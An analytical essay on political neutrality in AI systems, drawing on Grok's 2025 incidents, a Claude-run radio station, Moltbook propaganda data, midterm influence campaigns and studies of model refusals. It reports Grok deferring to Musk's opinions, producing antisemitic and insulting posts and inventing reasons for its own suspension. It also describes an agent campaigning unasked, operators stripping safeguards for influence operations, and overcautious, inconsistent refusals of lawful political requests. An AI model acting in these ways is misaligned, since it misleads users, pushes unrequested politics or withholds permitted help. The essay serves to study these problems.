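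xAI disabled the bot on X on the afternoon of 8 July, deleted posts, removed the outdated code and apologised. Within a week it had to fix two more faults in Grok 4, which Willison also documents. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found the viral posts and called itself "MechaHitler" again. Andon's stations got stuck on themes from their own recent broadcasts in a similar way, but Grok's earlier words came back to it through a search engine.

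The second fault was that when a user asked Grok what it thought, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that. The Decoder reports that Grok's reasoning included a search for Musk's views when it was asked about US immigration policy, but not when it was asked about the best type of mango. The system prompt didn't tell Grok to consult Musk, so the model had inferred for itself whose opinion it should give. xAI still tried to correct this through the prompt, adding a line that said Grok's responses "must stem from your independent analysis".

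### The Turkish court order

Grok's replies in Turkish that same week led to Turkey's first court order against an AI chatbot's posts. On 9 July, a criminal court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's content for insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) puts the number of posts at about 50. The laws behind the order allow up to four years in prison for such insults.

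Bianet reports that these replies, too, came after users asked Grok about political and religious figures, and that its answers were vulgar. This makes the case a poor example of a state silencing an AI system for criticising it, though people will probably cite it as one. Grok insulted both Erdoğan and Atatürk, who is a hero above all to Erdoğan's secular opponents, but insulting both camps did not help it in court.

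Bianet links the replies to the recent update. Their timing and tone suggest that the instructions behind the antisemitic posts also produced the replies, but xAI doesn't mention Turkey in its account of the July failure, so this is an inference.

The order did not ban Grok nationwide, though some reports said it did. The transport minister said Turkey had not imposed a total ban but would if necessary, and Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) found the chatbot still accessible there. Global Voices discusses the order alongside Turkey's treatment of human critics, such as the journalist Furkan Karabay, whom a court fined that month for insulting the president in social media posts. In September, a second order targeted Grok's whole X account on grounds of national security and public order. It had not yet been applied when Nazli reported it in *Turkey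 blocks access to Grok's X account* (2025).

### The Gaza suspension

X briefly suspended Grok's account on 11 August 2025, after the chatbot said that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Grok cited the International Court of Justice, the United Nations and Amnesty International. The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) reports that these statements were replies to several users.

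There was no official explanation for either the statements or the suspension. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reports that Grok gave several explanations, including a technical bug, X's rules on hateful conduct and users flagging wrong answers. Grok also told an AFP reporter that a July update had loosened its filters, and it accused Musk and xAI of "censoring me". Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know why it had happened.

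Musk's second point is probably right, whatever the true reason for the suspension was. A model can repeat an instruction that is in its context window, which is presumably why Grok's explanation in May turned out to be accurate. But it has no access to the reason a moderation system suspended its account unless someone adds that information to its context. When a user asks anyway, the model writes something plausible, and by August Grok could draw on many articles about xAI changing Grok's instructions. The July update also can't be the whole cause of the statements, because The New Arab notes that Grok had already called the war a genocide in March.

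After Grok returned, it gave a different answer, writing that the court had found a "plausible" risk of genocide, that intent was unproven and that war crimes were likely, according to Arab News' *xAI temporarily suspends Grok after Gaza genocide remarks* (2025). The new answer is more cautious and arguably more accurate about the court, but without an explanation from xAI, readers can't tell whether somebody corrected an error or softened a position that had become inconvenient.

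### Grok in November 2026

Grok still contradicts its owner, Elon Musk, in public. On 8 November 2026, Musk asked it to check a meme about slavery, and it rated the claims "mostly accurate". Another user then asked whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok said yes and cited several of the account's posts, including one that said being called a Nazi "feels like a compliment". In *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, Landymore (2026) presents the second reply as the chatbot turning on its creator.

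Each questioner got an answer that suited them. Sycophancy would produce this pattern, but so would honest fact-checking, since a meme's author can be a Nazi whether or not its claims are true. Landymore considers the meme misleading, which counts against the first reply. Asking Grok both questions again from neutral accounts would be a better test than debating two posts.

### Political propaganda on Moltbook

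Thousands of owners write the instructions for the agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, so there is no single prompt to inspect. The best figures on the site's politics come from *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026), which is based on a copy of the site exported on 5 March 2026, with 673,127 posts and 879,606 comments by 93,714 agents.

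OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini checked every post for political content and for propaganda. A post counted as political if it was mainly about public power, governance or conflict in society, and as propaganda if it deliberately tried to steer attitudes or behaviour with techniques such as fear appeals, slogans and name-calling. The model labelled 2.5% of posts as political and about 42% of those as propaganda too, which came to 7,012 posts, or 1.0% of the total.

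Two experts read a sample of 800 posts to check the labels. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The model's kappa with the experts was between 0.64 and 0.71, about as high as the experts' kappa with each other. If half the posts in a sample were propaganda, a kappa of 0.65 would mean agreement on roughly 83% of the sample. That's respectable, but it makes the 1.0% figure rough. If just one in 200 of the remaining posts was propaganda that the model missed, the true total would be over 10,000.

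Only 1,402 agents, or 1.5%, posted any political propaganda. Ten of them wrote 24% of it, nearly 170 posts each, while the other 1,392 averaged fewer than four.

Other agents mostly didn't take up the subject. Posts with political propaganda drew slightly more comments than ordinary posts (8.0 on average against 7.1), but 69% of those comments were neither political nor propaganda, compared with 80% under ordinary posts. The comment labels are less reliable than the post labels because the experts checked only posts. The model labelled 19% of the comments under ordinary posts as propaganda, about three times the rate for posts. If it was over-labelling comments, the true share of such neutral replies under propaganda posts was higher than 69%. These figures don't measure the effect on people, who can also read Moltbook.

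It's much harder to tell whose politics this was. Owners register the agents and write their prompts and persona files, which Jose and colleagues didn't examine. Jose and colleagues warn that one person may control several agents, and that some posts may come from people imitating agents. The ten most active propaganda accounts could be run by ten models that turned to politics on their own, as Claude did on the radio, or by one campaigner. Accounts are evidently easy to create, since *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had over 2.6 million registered agents by mid-February.

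Some community names suggest campaigners. In "26elections", 22 of the 27 posts were political propaganda, as were 19 of the 28 in "gotv", a common abbreviation for "get out the vote". Copying, another sign of an organised campaign, was less common. Of the 347 agents that repeatedly posted political propaganda in a single community, 71 mostly repeated themselves. Of the 239 agents that posted it in several communities, only 17 reused nearly the same message across them.

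The definition of propaganda raises the same difficulty, because it requires a deliberate attempt to further somebody's aims, and a classifier given only the text can't distinguish the owner's aims from the model's. The study shows how much political propaganda appeared on a site for agents, but it can't show how much of it the agents would have written if no person had wanted it.

### Agents and the 2026 midterms

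By September 2026, states were deliberately using AI agents for political propaganda. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, cite US officials and security researchers who attribute such campaigns to Iran, China and groups in Israel. Hundreds of agents, built on freely downloadable Chinese models, opened networks of fake accounts and filled them with false political posts. In most cases, their operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally prevent this. The agents worked with minimal human interaction, but people had chosen their political aims. Someone scrolling past might still be unable to tell such an account from one run by an agent whose politics nobody chose.

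US campaigns also used AI systems to talk to voters during the midterms. *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (Javaid, 2026) describes bots that text with voters in a candidate's style. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns use the bots to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. A voter may get a message that no staff member has read, but will know which side it is meant to help.

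A case from Texas was closer to Grok's. On 20 October, the day after early voting began there, a fake video accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. This could have happened without either company intending it or either model having a political leaning, because a system that answers from recent web pages can repeat a smear it finds there.

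X also lets AI systems write Community Notes, the corrections that appear under misleading posts. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes building one of these systems for election rumours and reports that X itself ran the six systems that dominated the programme. The notes can be as political as anything Grok writes, but unlike Grok's replies, they appear only after enough raters with differing perspectives have judged them fair and accurate.

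The table groups the cases by whether anyone had asked the system about the subject.

| Case | Had anyone asked? | Cause of the political content |
|---|---|---|
| BabyQ and XiaoBing, 2017 | Yes | Not established |
| Grok on Musk, Trump and misinformation, February 2025 | Yes | An unapproved line in the prompt, confirmed by xAI |
| Grok on Erdoğan and Atatürk, July 2025 | Yes | Not established; probably the same instructions as the antisemitic posts |
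| Grok on Gaza, August 2025 | Yes | Not established |
| Grok on Musk and a Nazi account, November 2026 | Yes | Not established |
| Google's and Microsoft's tools on Talarico, October 2026 | Presumably | Falsehoods from a fake video |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | In some threads | Three outdated instructions, according to xAI's tests |
| Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | No user had | An unauthorised prompt change, according to xAI |
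| Claude's radio station, 2026 | No | Not established |
| Political propaganda on Moltbook, 2026 | Unknown | Not established; the owners' instructions are unknown |
| Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns, 2026 | Yes, the people running them | The aims of those people |

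## The case for neutral AI agents

Liberals have reason to object to xAI moving Grok's answers to the right in July 2025, and conservatives have as much reason to object to Claude's radio station. A rule that AI agents should favour neither side would meet both complaints without settling who is right about immigration. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a similar rule as the default for their models. The case for it starts with the number of people a single model talks to.

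### One model and millions of users

A popular model gives roughly the same answer to everyone who asks, while a columnist who tells readers how to vote competes with other columnists who tell them the opposite. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the model's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", and suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and looking for the best response to all of them. If the message is a question about a tax bill, the 1,000 will include supporters, opponents and undecided people, and a slanted answer pushes all of them the same way.

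A model's influence on voters could matter even if it is weak. Suppose 20,000 voters in a county ask the same model about a judicial race, and its answer changes one vote in 50. That moves 400 votes, all to the same candidate. If they instead asked 20,000 friends and relatives, much of the advice would cancel out.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 5.75% of US conversations on the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. On Election Day those shares were about 10% and more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

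People asked outright whom or what to vote for in only about one in 10,000 US conversations in the earlier sample. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters usually know least about these contests, so a political lean in the model would probably matter most there. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in Los Angeles County, Mia Taylor, who faced dozens of local contests, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude at first declined to answer.

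Users also didn't choose the model's politics. Someone who tunes in to a partisan talk show knows what to expect, but people pick a chatbot because it writes good code, or because their employer pays for it. Anthropic argues that a model fails to respect its users' independence if it argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with some arguments. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes the more practical point that ChatGPT works as a tool for exploring ideas only if people trust it to be objective.

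Another argument for neutrality is that reasonable people disagree. Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible, but they still give several reasons for wanting it: it leaves people free to make their own decisions, it treats their viewpoints with equal respect, and it's hard to know which viewpoint is best. The last reason is especially strong for AI agents, because often nobody knows where an agent's opinion came from. Nobody has established why Claude's station took up immigration enforcement. Its view may be correct, but how it formed that view gives listeners no reason to think so.

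### Trust across parties

Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy, and wants Claude to deserve that trust. This trust is also useful outside political arguments. During the midterms, both Anthropic and OpenAI supplied voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation, but a voter who thinks a chatbot is biased against their party may not believe the registration deadlines it gives.

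The companies also have selfish reasons to be neutral. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* describes AI companies as on the defensive against accusations from the right that their models are biased against conservatives. Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, and that an executive order had restricted which models federal agencies may buy. A company with these incentives might prefer a silent model even when silence is a mistake, though the incentives don't make the argument for neutrality wrong.

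Anthropic isn't neutral in its own spending. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that the money went to Public First, a group backing congressional candidates who want safety rules for AI. So the company was supporting candidates in races that its model was supposed to stay out of. I know of no evidence that the donation affected Claude's answers,

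 but a voter who dislikes those candidates could reasonably wonder whether it did.

### From a private chat to an audience

Parts of this argument are weaker when an agent publishes instead of answering a user. Listeners can switch off, and a station can't persuade many people if hardly anyone is listening. Claude's station campaigned for most of the winter with almost no audience.

On the other hand, a chatbot user can object or ask for the other side's case, which most radio listeners can't do. Thousands of operators may also build agents on the same model. If 1,000 of those agents read the same news story and took up the same cause, they would look to the public like 1,000 separate voices in agreement. Their agreement might reflect only one company's training, whereas a march of 1,000 people is evidence that 1,000 people care. The argument from scale is therefore more about a model's default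 behavior across all its deployments than about any one agent.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic puts its guidance on politics in a part of Claude's constitution about protecting people's ability to think for themselves. By default, Claude should give balanced information, stay accurate on sensitive topics and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. It should make the best case for most viewpoints if asked, and try to represent several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus.

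Under the same passage, Claude should generally avoid "unsolicited political opinions". This clause applies most directly to unprompted speech, but it is unclear whose request would make an opinion solicited. Andon's request for a radio personality might count, but no listener had asked for opinions.

Anthropic gives a similar list in its 2025 post on political bias and adds that Claude should be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. The list applies to Anthropic's own platforms. Anthropic says in a footnote that customers who use Claude through its programming interface don't have to follow these standards and can configure the model to reflect their own values, within the usage policy. An agent that runs a radio station presumably uses that interface.

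Anthropic uses both training and a system prompt to keep Claude even-handed. The system prompt on Claude.ai includes explicit instructions about politics, which the company says can make a substantial difference. An agent that runs through the programming interface doesn't get that prompt, so it has only its training unless the operator writes instructions.

That training has included rewarding models for responses that fit certain character traits, which are written in the first person. Most of the political traits Anthropic has published concern conversations, such as answering questions so that nobody could identify the model as liberal or conservative. A broader one commits the model to not generating rhetoric that could "sow division" or serve as propaganda, whether or not anyone has asked a question. Claude's station is hard to reconcile with this trait. Anthropic has used traits of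 this kind since early 2024, so they presumably shaped Haiku 4.5. If so, the model didn't keep to them over weeks of broadcasting.

OpenAI's rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, has a principle called "Seeking the Truth Together", which OpenAI summarises as keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. To test for this, the company looks for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
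- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue where several legitimate views exist, unless the user asked for one side
- refusing political questions without a valid reason

Of the kinds of bias that OpenAI tests for, opinions and one-sided coverage can occur in a broadcast as easily as in a chat, but the other three can occur only in response to something a user has said. OpenAI's definition of the opinion category makes no exception for opinions that a user has invited, so it is stricter than Anthropic's word "unsolicited". The test also covers only ChatGPT's text replies and leaves out behaviour tied to web search, which Claude's agent used to find its cause. The phrase "with the user in control" means little on air, because listeners have no control over the broadcast.

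OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) contains the closest thing to a rule for agents that publish. It prohibits using the company's products to create or distribute mass campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but allows campaigns to use them for "human-directed work" such as planning and translation. An agent that posted endorsements all day would clearly break this rule, but one that campaigned against immigration enforcement without naming a candidate or party might not.

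Anthropic's election rules focus on deception and forbid deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics, and misleading claims about voting. Before releasing two models this spring, Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. This result is reassuring about deliberate misuse of Claude, but less so about an agent that nobody has asked to campaign, because it has no request to refuse.

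The remaining midterm measures help people who ask a chatbot questions. NewsRadio710's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026) lists voting details for each state, election-night results, and work with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the McCain Institute to detect misuse. It also mentions a 99% score on Anthropic's own test of even-handedness.

### Judges, civil servants and radio hosts

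Judges and civil servants are the obvious human examples for AI agents to follow on political restraint. People don't choose which judge hears their case or which official handles their claim, and both have to serve supporters of every party. An AI model that millions of people use is in much the same position.

The comparison with judges supports only limited silence. A judge stays out of party politics but can still rule against the government or find that an officer broke the law. Neutrality requires the judge to hear both sides before reaching that finding. By this standard, Claude's agent was wrong to condemn the White House based on a web search within a day or so of the shooting. The same criticism would be much easier to defend after a trial.

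Judges also work inside institutions that catch their mistakes. They publish reasons, higher courts can overturn them, and a judge with a stake in a case is supposed to step aside. No higher court reviews what an AI agent says, and Claude can't easily step aside when a user asks about AI regulation, a subject on which its developer is spending millions.

Civil servants are a worse analogy for AI agents. Their political restraint makes sense because they work for politicians whom voters elected and can remove. Nobody elected Anthropic or Andon Labs, so an agent that defers to them isn't deferring to the public.

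Anthropic makes a looser comparison, to most professionals who deal with the public. A pharmacist who volunteered opinions on border policy would annoy many customers. But talk radio hosts also deal with the public, and many people listen to them for their opinions. How much restraint the comparison implies therefore depends on the agent's job, which the operator chooses.

### Why full neutrality is impossible

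The main objection is that no agent can be neutral. Fisher and colleagues argue that moderation is itself a position, that silence favours the stronger side, and that even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares.

They also argue that nobody could confirm that an agent was neutral. If neutrality means neutral consequences, those are too uncertain to judge, and if it means neutral intentions, outsiders can't fully know them.

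The technical obstacles are more familiar. Models learn from text and ratings produced by people, and both contain bias, some of it deliberate. A model's output is also partly random, so a model that is neutral on average can still be slanted in a particular case. This randomness matters more for a broadcaster than for a chatbot, because a broadcaster's whole audience hears the same slip, while a chatbot's slips in both directions go to different people and may roughly balance.

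I think the claim about silence is the most important of these for AI agents, and it is much stronger in some cases than in others.

When officers kill someone, the public hears the government's account whether or not an AI agent speaks, so if the agent stays silent, one fewer source challenges that account. In a dispute over tax rates between two well-funded parties, it's unclear which side the agent's silence would help.

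Even if no agent is perfectly neutral, some may be closer to neutral than others. GPT's station and Claude's both fell short of perfect neutrality, but few listeners would call them equally partisan. Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and conclude that developers should try to approximate it. Anthropic likewise says that Claude's ethics are not fully neutral. Where neutrality isn't possible, it aims for value judgments that a wide range of people can feel reasonably comfortable with.

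Approximating neutrality still has drawbacks. Fisher and colleagues note that people may prefer a model that has opinions, especially ones they share, and may see a neutral model as censored. Equal treatment also lets in more misinformation when the evidence for some viewpoints is weaker than for others.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques and define each formally. In the definitions, M is the AI system, x is the input, which they define as a user's query, and M(x) is the system's output. They compare the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, meaning the user's control over what information they get. The last column lists the qualities each technique lacks, by their comparison.

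| Technique | Formal definition | In words | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | The output is empty | Usefulness, user agency |
| Avoidance | dist(M(x), y*) > k | The output is at least a distance k in meaning from the direct answer, y* | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | The output contains all m reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | An output with bias i comes with a description of that bias | Safety, fairness |
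| Uniform neutrality | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L) | The output stays about the same when facts about the user or topic change from K to L | User agency |
| Reflective neutrality | For every user Uⱼ, use Mⱼ | Each user gets a system that shares their bias, j | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | Mᵢ with B(i) | A system with bias i comes with a description of that bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k | The outputs of the n available systems vary by more than k | Safety, clarity |

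The first four techniques apply to a single response. Uniform neutrality, reflective neutrality and system transparency apply to a system's behaviour as a whole, and neutrality through diversity applies to all the systems on the market.

Fisher and colleagues offer a decision tree for choosing among the techniques for a single response. The first step is to determine whether the user wants information or an opinion, and a later step is to determine whether the topic has several commonly debated sides. "Should we have slavery?" does not, so the model should simply answer it.

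Models can get this step wrong by being too cautious. The researchers tested several models on 48 statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought deserved direct answers. GPT-4o answered directly in 65% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8%, presented several viewpoints in 69% and avoided the question in 17%. Both models date from 2024, and GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, so the exact figures don't matter much now. But a developer that trains hard for balance can evidently produce a model that treats basic rights as an open debate.

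### An hour to fill after a killing

Suppose an agent runs a radio station that mixes music and talk. At two o'clock, its news search returns a report that federal officers have shot and killed a driver. The officers' agency says she drove at them, two witnesses say she was turning away, and no video has come out. No listener has called or written, and the agent has to fill the time until three.

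Fisher and colleagues designed the decision tree mainly for users' questions, so it doesn't help here, where nobody has asked one. The formal definitions have the same problem, since x stands for a user's query. The closest substitute for a query is everything in the agent's context window, including its persona, its instructions and the news report.

With that substitution, strict refusal means an hour of dead air. The agent could instead play records and ignore the story, but refusal would then lose its main advantage, which is that a chatbot user can see the model has declined to answer. Listeners who hear an hour of music can't tell whether the agent refused to cover the shooting, missed it or thought it unimportant. The agent could announce that it doesn't discuss politics, but this would treat the woman's death as a political topic, which some listeners would resent.

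Avoidance means staying away from a direct answer, but when nobody has asked a question, there is no direct answer to avoid. An operator could choose one, such as a verdict on whether the shooting was justified, and have the agent talk about something nearby, such as which roads are closed or when the law lets officers shoot. Reporting road closures is harmless, but an explanation of the law could be entirely accurate and still sound like a defence of the officers. A larger k, which moves the agent further from the verdict, makes this less likely, but if k is large enough, the agent will be talking about something unrelated to the shooting, such as the weather.

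An agent can practise reflective neutrality without being asked a question, but only with a known user. A single broadcast can't match the views of listeners who disagree with each other. The agent could match the majority, but that would make it an ordinary partisan station. It could match individuals when replying to them on X, but xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on instructions to do something very similar. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that personalised systems may reinforce users' biases. This seems a good enough reason to rule out the technique for replies that anyone can read.

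Reasonable pluralism works even when nobody has asked the agent a question. The agent can report the agency's account and the witnesses' account, say that no video is available, and add what officials and protesters are demanding. It has to decide which views are reasonable, and that can change during the day. If a video released at half past two shows the car turning away, giving both accounts equal weight becomes both-sidesism. Unlike someone reading a written answer, a radio listener who tunes in for three minutes may hear only the witnesses' account, so the agent should put both accounts in the same short bulletin instead of giving each its own segment.

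Under output transparency, the agent could deliver a fierce monologue against the officers, provided it told listeners that it was giving a one-sided opinion. This doesn't depend on anyone asking a question, but people who tuned in late would miss the label. The agent would also have to recognise its own slant. Fisher and colleagues warn that a model analysing its own output may amplify its biases, and that no classifier exists specifically for political bias. Even with a label, the monologue would still reach the audience and have whatever effect it has on them.

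Uniform neutrality suits the station better than the other techniques. The facts that change from K to L can concern the topic instead of the user. In the paper's example, a model asked how it feels about Donald Trump should express a similar sentiment when asked about Barack Obama. An operator could give the agent two copies of the news report, one with a Republican president in office and one with a Democrat, and compare the scripts. The only weakness the table lists for this technique is the loss of personalisation, which doesn't matter here because a broadcast isn't personalised.

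This test still allows a lot of political speech, since an agent that denounced every president's officers with equal fury would pass. If the operator changes more than the president's party, someone also has to decide which stories are equivalent. The counterpart to officers killing a driver might be a driver killing an officer, or a killing by someone the authorities had failed to deport, and people will disagree along political lines about which to choose.

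System transparency also works when nobody has asked a question, and radio stations already identify themselves on air. Every hour, the agent could name the model and the operator and say which way the model leans in tests. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" that would break down a model's leanings, for instance on economic issues, on social issues and towards the establishment. The last measure would have been useful for Claude's station. Someone has to design the label, though, and Fisher and colleagues note that a government could abuse a mandatory one by making it show how far a model supports the current leader. A label for the model would also miss any leanings the agent had since picked up from its own broadcasts.

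No single station can achieve neutrality through diversity, but Andon's four stations came close to being a small test of it. Their output varied enormously. The formal definition would count this in their favour, but it rewards variance even when the output leans one way overall. If stations are scored from −1 for strongly left to +1 for strongly right, scores of −1, 0, 0 and 0 have a variance of 0.19, while scores of −0.6, 0, 0 and +0.6 have a variance of 0.18. The first group therefore counts as slightly more neutral, although it leans left overall and the second is balanced. A better definition would also require the average to be near the middle, which brings back the problem of defining the middle. Fisher and colleagues report that most current models lean liberal, so adding more stations wouldn't necessarily balance the output.

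An operator who wanted neutrality could combine three of the techniques for this hour. The agent would read a two-minute bulletin giving both accounts, in a format the operator had tested with the parties swapped. It would then identify itself and return to the music. It would leave out calls to action and wouldn't use the next song to comment on the news.

That deals with the hour from two to three, but Claude's station promoted its cause for weeks. The eight definitions cover what a system says in response to an input, not how often it returns to a subject. An agent that read a fair bulletin about the same shooting every hour for eight weeks would air it 1,344 times. Each bulletin could count as neutral while the station was still campaigning. The operator would also need a rule about repetition, such as dropping the story until something new happens.

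## The case for AI that criticises governments

Suppose a video released on the evening of the shooting shows the car turning away from the officers, but their agency stands by its statement. A station that drops the story, or keeps treating the two accounts as equal, spares the agency some embarrassment. People who want AI systems to be able to criticise governments worry about cases like this. They think a system should say what the evidence supports even when that damages those in power, and should help people who want to make the criticism themselves.

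It's easy to slide from that view into a much broader one, because criticising a government can mean any of these:

- stating a damaging fact, such as that the video contradicts the agency's account
- helping a user to criticise, for example by writing a flyer for a protest against the agency
- condemning a government unasked, as Claude's radio station did when it denounced the White House

The argument for stating facts is that listeners need to know them, and the argument for helping users is that users are free to speak. Neither gives an AI agent a reason to denounce anyone on its own initiative.

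### Stating what the evidence supports

Voters can't judge a government on things they don't know about, and governments have reasons to keep quiet about their mistakes. Supporters of neutrality such as Fisher and colleagues accept this point when they warn against both-sidesism.

xAI goes further and presents truth as the point of the company. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* quotes Elon Musk promising "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". A version of Grok's system prompt that NDTV quotes told the chatbot not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and to stick to "truth-seeking and neutrality".

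Distrust of authority is useful when an official statement is false. It is risky as a standing instruction, because a chatbot gets much of its evidence about current events from officials and news organisations, and a model that discounts them has to rely on something else. For a while, Grok 4 relied on Musk's opinions. Grok's February 2025 prompt also fell short of xAI's aim of truth-seeking, because it included a line that shielded Musk and Donald Trump. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's Igor Babuschkin replied that the system was working as it should, since users could read the prompt and had caught the line. That is a fair defence of publishing prompts, but it means the promise of truth-seeking is worth little unless outsiders can check it.

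### Helping people who want to criticise

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, argues that AI models should help users with lawful topics. Its researchers Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) warn that models which refuse such topics, or systematically favour certain viewpoints, risk "creating and entrenching orthodoxies". Companies are building the same few models into search engines, email and word processors, so refusals together affect which opinions are easy to express, even though people can still write the text unaided. BIDD's *AI Guardrails as the New Censors of Democratic Debate* similarly criticises guardrails that keep models off contested political topics, but defends those that stop models from writing Nazi propaganda.

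The case for neutrality and the case for AI that criticises governments both start from the number of people a single model talks to. This scale is a reason for the model not to push its own opinions and not to get in the way of people expressing theirs. A model can do both by not sharing its own political views and by writing political flyers for anyone who asks.

Models have become much more willing to help with controversial prompts. In a 2024 study by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, most chatbots refused over 40% of the prompts. In 2025, the think tank sent 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models and found that refusals had fallen. The full 2025 report, *That Violates My Policies*, describes outright refusal as rare. It ranks Grok 4 highest for "free-speech culture" and Alibaba's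 Qwen3 lowest. Most of the models were more willing to argue a position in the abstract than to write a social media post about it.

Grok 4 got a perfect score on the contentious prompts in a report published three months after Grok's antisemitic posts. The score measures how willing a model is to engage, not whether its answers are correct. People who care most about truth may therefore want a different model from people who care most about free expression, even though both groups call for AI that is willing to criticise governments.

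Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also limit their argument to general-purpose systems. They think strict controls are often appropriate for a customer service bot, because people don't use one to explore ideas. The same exemption could arguably cover an agent that plays records, but it could not cover one that presents the news.

### The Oversight Board's ten models

The most detailed evidence on whether AI models help users criticise governments is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is a body of experts that Meta created and funds to rule on its content moderation. In March 2026, it sent seven kinds of request to ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two kinds were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two were for text that justified or satirised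 violence.

The Board made each request about ten jurisdictions, with four targets in each: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government in general. With five repeats, this came to 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a response. Five of the jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish criticism of the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no laws against such criticism or rarely enforce them. The Board sent every request in English from an internet address in Australia, with a system prompt telling the model to follow the user's instructions exactly.

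The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14% of those about the permissive ones. They refused 41% of opinion questions about each group, and nearly all requests involving violence, wherever the target was.

The averages hide large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for flyers and limericks that the Board gives for eight of the ten:

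| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Three of the models had essentially no gap, so a developer can evidently avoid one. A single company-wide policy is unlikely to explain Google's results, because Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the restrictive requests.

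In *Chilling Political Dissent*, requests about China had the highest refusal rate, at 45% according to Calvert (2026). A summary on CounterVortex lists Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia as the rest of the top four. Taiwan, a democracy with strong protection for speech, was fifth. Its average across the Board's figures for each model is about 24%, compared with about 11% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Turkey, which prosecutes people for insulting its president, ranked below Taiwan. So a jurisdiction's speech laws only roughly predict its refusal rate. Much of Taiwan's figure comes from Anthropic's models, and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan.

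The results for individual leaders are hard to defend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump and against King Charles every time the Board asked, but never wrote one against Xi Jinping, Thailand's King Vajiralongkorn or Saudi Arabia's Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. Its refusal to write one against Turkey's President Erdoğan included the sentence "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country," which the flyers against Trump and King Charles clearly contradict.

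Even-handedness requires an AI to treat a request for a flyer against Trump the same way as a request for a flyer against Xi. If it writes one and refuses the other, people who want neutral AI should object as strongly as free-speech groups do.

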